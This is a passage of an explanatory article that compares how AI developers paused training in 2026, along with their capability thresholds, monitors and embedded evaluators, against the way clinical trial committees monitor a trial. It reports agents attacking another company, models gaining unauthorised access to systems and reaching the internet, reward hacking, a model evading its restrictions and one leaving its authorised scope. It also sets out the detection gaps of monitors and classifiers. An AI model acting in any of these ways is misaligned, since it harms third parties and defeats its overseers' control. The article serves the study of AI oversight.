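The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its article does not give the rate at which the classifier blocked safe commands.

Auto mode has its own stopping rule. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if it can't make progress. This is a sensible precaution, but the person may take over late in a long session, and at that stage testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. The limit of 20 also stays the same however long the session runs. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions, a run containing only safe actions would reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 actions.

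Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety system flags auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

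### Thresholds for whole models

Developers have also made rules for when to stop training or releasing a model. Early versions scheduled tests by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, required them whenever effective compute more than doubled. Over a 64-fold increase, the first rule would give three tests and the second six.

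Training compute resembles a trial's information fraction because it sets the date of each look without anyone choosing it, but it doesn't measure evidence. A model trained with four times as much compute may have new abilities that the developer knows nothing about until someone tests for them. Training also has no planned total of compute, so a developer can't divide an error allowance among the looks as a trial does.

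The rules also say what happens if a test finds a dangerous ability. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. OpenAI's early framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards, on a scale that ended at "critical". Whether work stopped therefore depended on a judgment of how much the safeguards had lowered the score.

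Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for this condition is that a pause by one developer achieves little if less careful rivals continue. The objection is that a close rival almost always exists, so the condition may never be met. The equivalent in a trial would be a harm limit that applies only if the makers of competing drugs are well behind. Anthropic has since said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together as soon as possible.

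OpenAI defines its current threshold for "Critical" cyber capability in words rather than numbers. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Experts have to judge what counts as "many" and "new", much as they judge serious events in the PACUTI antibiotic trial.

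On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, met this threshold. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. As at an approval checkpoint, OpenAI did not require evidence that the model was dangerous before restricting the work. Further tests led the company to conclude on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. By then OpenAI thought its safeguards were strong enough for a release, with access to the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group.

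OpenAI has also adopted a rule for pausing work during a run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the activity of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in training and testing. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are therefore expected to stop when in doubt, whereas the CAST committee continued. A dangerous run could still last about an hour after the first sign, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that needed about an hour to find a way around its restrictions. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work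 it monitors.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses the two companies have described or news organisations have reported. The third column shows whether each pause followed from a rule the company had already published.

| Pause | What prompted it | Published rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: changes to training environments, about a month | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could check them | No |
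| OpenAI, by July: internal access to a long-running model | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed | No |
| OpenAI, July to August: training of its latest models for release, two weeks | An attack by its agents on another company, and early signs about Astra | Partly |
| Anthropic, summer: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during tests | No |
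| OpenAI, August: Astra work below the new security standard | Tests that could not rule out the Critical threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models, 11 days | A research model reaching the internet through a configuration error | Not for a pause this broad |
| OpenAI, September: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Unclear |

Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that the framework required the slowdown. The two-week training pause is harder to classify, because OpenAI gives both the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.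 That is close to a trial stopping at a planned interim analysis, because the decision followed a test rather than an accident. But it's not clear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand what result would stop the release.

The attack in July was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had put no other model at the Critical level, so the threshold would not have prevented the attack. The threshold measures what a model can do, but the attack also depended on what the agents chose to do and on weak containment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It did not know at the time where the attack came from, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

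Neither company's pre-release tests gave warning of the failures. OpenAI says its existing tests had not captured the long-running model's behaviour, and Anthropic says its audits gave no sign of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. Both companies then added tests based on the failures, which should help with similar failures but may not help with new kinds.

During the April freeze, Anthropic staff flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use for faults, including reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task). The company later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A non-binding rule depends on the judgment of the people who may overrule it, and written reasons for each dismissal would at least let someone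 check that judgment later.

Anthropic's least disruptive stop came in February, when signs of reward hacking appeared during the training of one model. Staff could reverse the mistake because they had saved a copy of the model three days earlier. They returned to that copy, corrected the training environments and continued.

Restarting after a pause also requires a decision. In April Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could return to training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in September OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. In both cases the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it was safe. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses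 during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

These records come mostly from the companies, which may not publish a stop that followed an existing rule and drew no attention. The list could therefore make stops decided by judgement after an incident look more common than they are. Perez looked at a wider set of cases and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. For agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop the system, while for informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents under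 a fixed protocol, and such collections leave out unreported harm.

### Embedded evaluators compared with a trial's committee

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September 2026, both signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

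Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, just as a trial's sponsor pays its committee. The larger concern is that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which would probably raise questions under a trial committee's conflict-of-interest policy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

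OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people |
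| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

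A data monitoring committee usually knows more about a trial's results than the sponsor does, but outside evaluators of AI systems know less than the developer because they see only what their agreement covers. The reasons for secrecy also differ. Interim trial results need protecting only until the trial ends, while developers mainly want to protect trade secrets, which have no end date and can include the evidence needed to judge a risk.

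Control over publication has therefore been the main point of dispute. Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for confidential material to be removed from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI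 had recently dismissed argue that this structure makes it easy to hide things.

Even evaluators who only test a finished model have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with Astra and got four. According to an industry standard, at least 20 are often necessary. A trial committee that received the data four days before a drug went on sale would have little chance of influencing the decision.

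Neither kind of body can itself stop the work, but PACUTI's investigators must explain in writing if they reject their committee's recommendation. The terms that OpenAI's assessors have announced provide for reports, but do not require OpenAI to ask whether a training run should continue, or to respond if an assessor says that it should not.

An evaluator who disagrees with an AI developer has few places to take the disagreement, whereas AstraZeneca's trial committee could write to the government bodies supporting its trial. No law requires outside evaluation of AI models, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may start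 again.

Governments can still intervene without such a law. In June 2026 the American government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the flaw was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier to block the method.
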